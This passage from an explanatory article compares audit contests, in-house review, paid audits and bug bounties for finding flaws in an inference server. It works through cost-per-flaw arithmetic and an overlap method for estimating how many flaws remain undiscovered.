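Contest records are more useful for deciding how many people to involve. Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024) covers about three years of Code4rena contests. For each contest, the analysis identified the smallest group of entrants who together found every credited flaw. The number of successful entrants nearly doubled over the period, but this group stayed about the same size. In theory, the sponsors could have hired only the small group and saved the rest of the prize money.

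In practice, the sponsor of an open contest can't know in advance who will take part. Consensys Diligence, which sells audits itself, tried adding entrants in order of skill and found that the first few contributed most of the value, though weaker entrants still added some. When one of the ten top-ranked auditors found anything in a contest, flaws that only that auditor reported made up an average of 8.9% of the contest's severity-weighted value. A contest may therefore miss serious flaws if such an auditor doesn't enter.

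This supports inviting a few proven people and leaving some money for newcomers. It doesn't show that contests are better or worse than audits, and Consensys Diligence warns against reading it that way.

Most direct comparisons come from companies that sell audits. Sherlock's *When Audits Go Head-to-Head* claims that Sherlock's crowdsourced audits beat those of traditional firms. In one case, Sherlock complains that the rival firm labelled problems with code comments as "major", so the two sides disagreed about what to count. Runtime Verification, an audit firm, objects that contest entrants may skip code that seems unlikely to contain a unique, severe flaw. The incentives make this plausible, but the firm also benefits from saying it. A fair trial would give both groups the same version of the code and the same budget, then have outsiders rate the findings.

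### In-house first, then an audit, then a bounty?

Security specialists often advise companies to search their own code first, then hire auditors, and open a bounty last. Katie Moussouris, who has long criticized how companies use bounties, thinks companies should learn to investigate flaws and test patches before paying freelancers, according to Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money*.

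The cost figures support this order for easy flaws. Suppose an employee paid $3,000 a week spends ten weeks on the inference server and finds 20 easy flaws. The developer pays $30,000, or $1,500 per flaw. If hunters had reported the same 20 flaws first, the developer would have paid $120,000, even at the higher share of valid reports.

An automated search can be cheaper still. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reports an average cost of 22 cents per project for its own AI tool. Inference servers are larger than most smart contracts, and someone still has to check the results. But even at a thousand times that cost, or $220, a run on a server would cost less than checking a single report from a bounty hunter.

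However, a good earlier search makes a bounty more expensive. In the earlier example, the hunter spent $100 on a search and needed a reward of about $4,760 to break even. If the audit cuts the hunter's chance of finding a flaw from 5% to 2%, the reward has to rise to about $11,900. If 15% of reports are valid, each confirmed flaw then costs nearly $14,000, including the cost of checking reports.

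Atefi and colleagues, however, advise steering browser bug hunters towards development releases, which seems to support bringing outsiders in earlier. A developer's own staff could catch many early flaws, but insiders tend to overlook problems they haven't imagined, such as the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests. A small group of invited hunters could spend a week on the server at the start, so that employees and auditors know which assumptions to question.

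The order also makes no sense for software already in use. Attackers won't wait for the audit to finish, and someone who finds a flaw by accident needs a way to report it. The developer should open a reporting channel at once, even if it starts paying rewards later.

Searching in stages also lets the developer use the overlap method to estimate how many flaws remain. It can repair the flaws its employees find on the live server but give the auditors a copy from before the repairs. If the employees found 30 flaws and the auditors find 20, including six of the same ones, about 56 probably remain undiscovered and more searching is worthwhile. *Vulnerability Forecasting* cautions that such an estimate may have little value if developers change the code quickly, since they may add new flaws faster than they remove old ones. For a server that changes every week, the developer would have to repeat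 the exercise regularly.

The developer can also use the rate at which auditors find flaws to decide when to switch to bounty hunters. If the auditors find three flaws a week at first and one every two weeks by the end, the cost per flaw rises from about $3,300 to $20,000. Hunters, at $14,000 per flaw, are then cheaper, unless the auditors still haven't read some important code.
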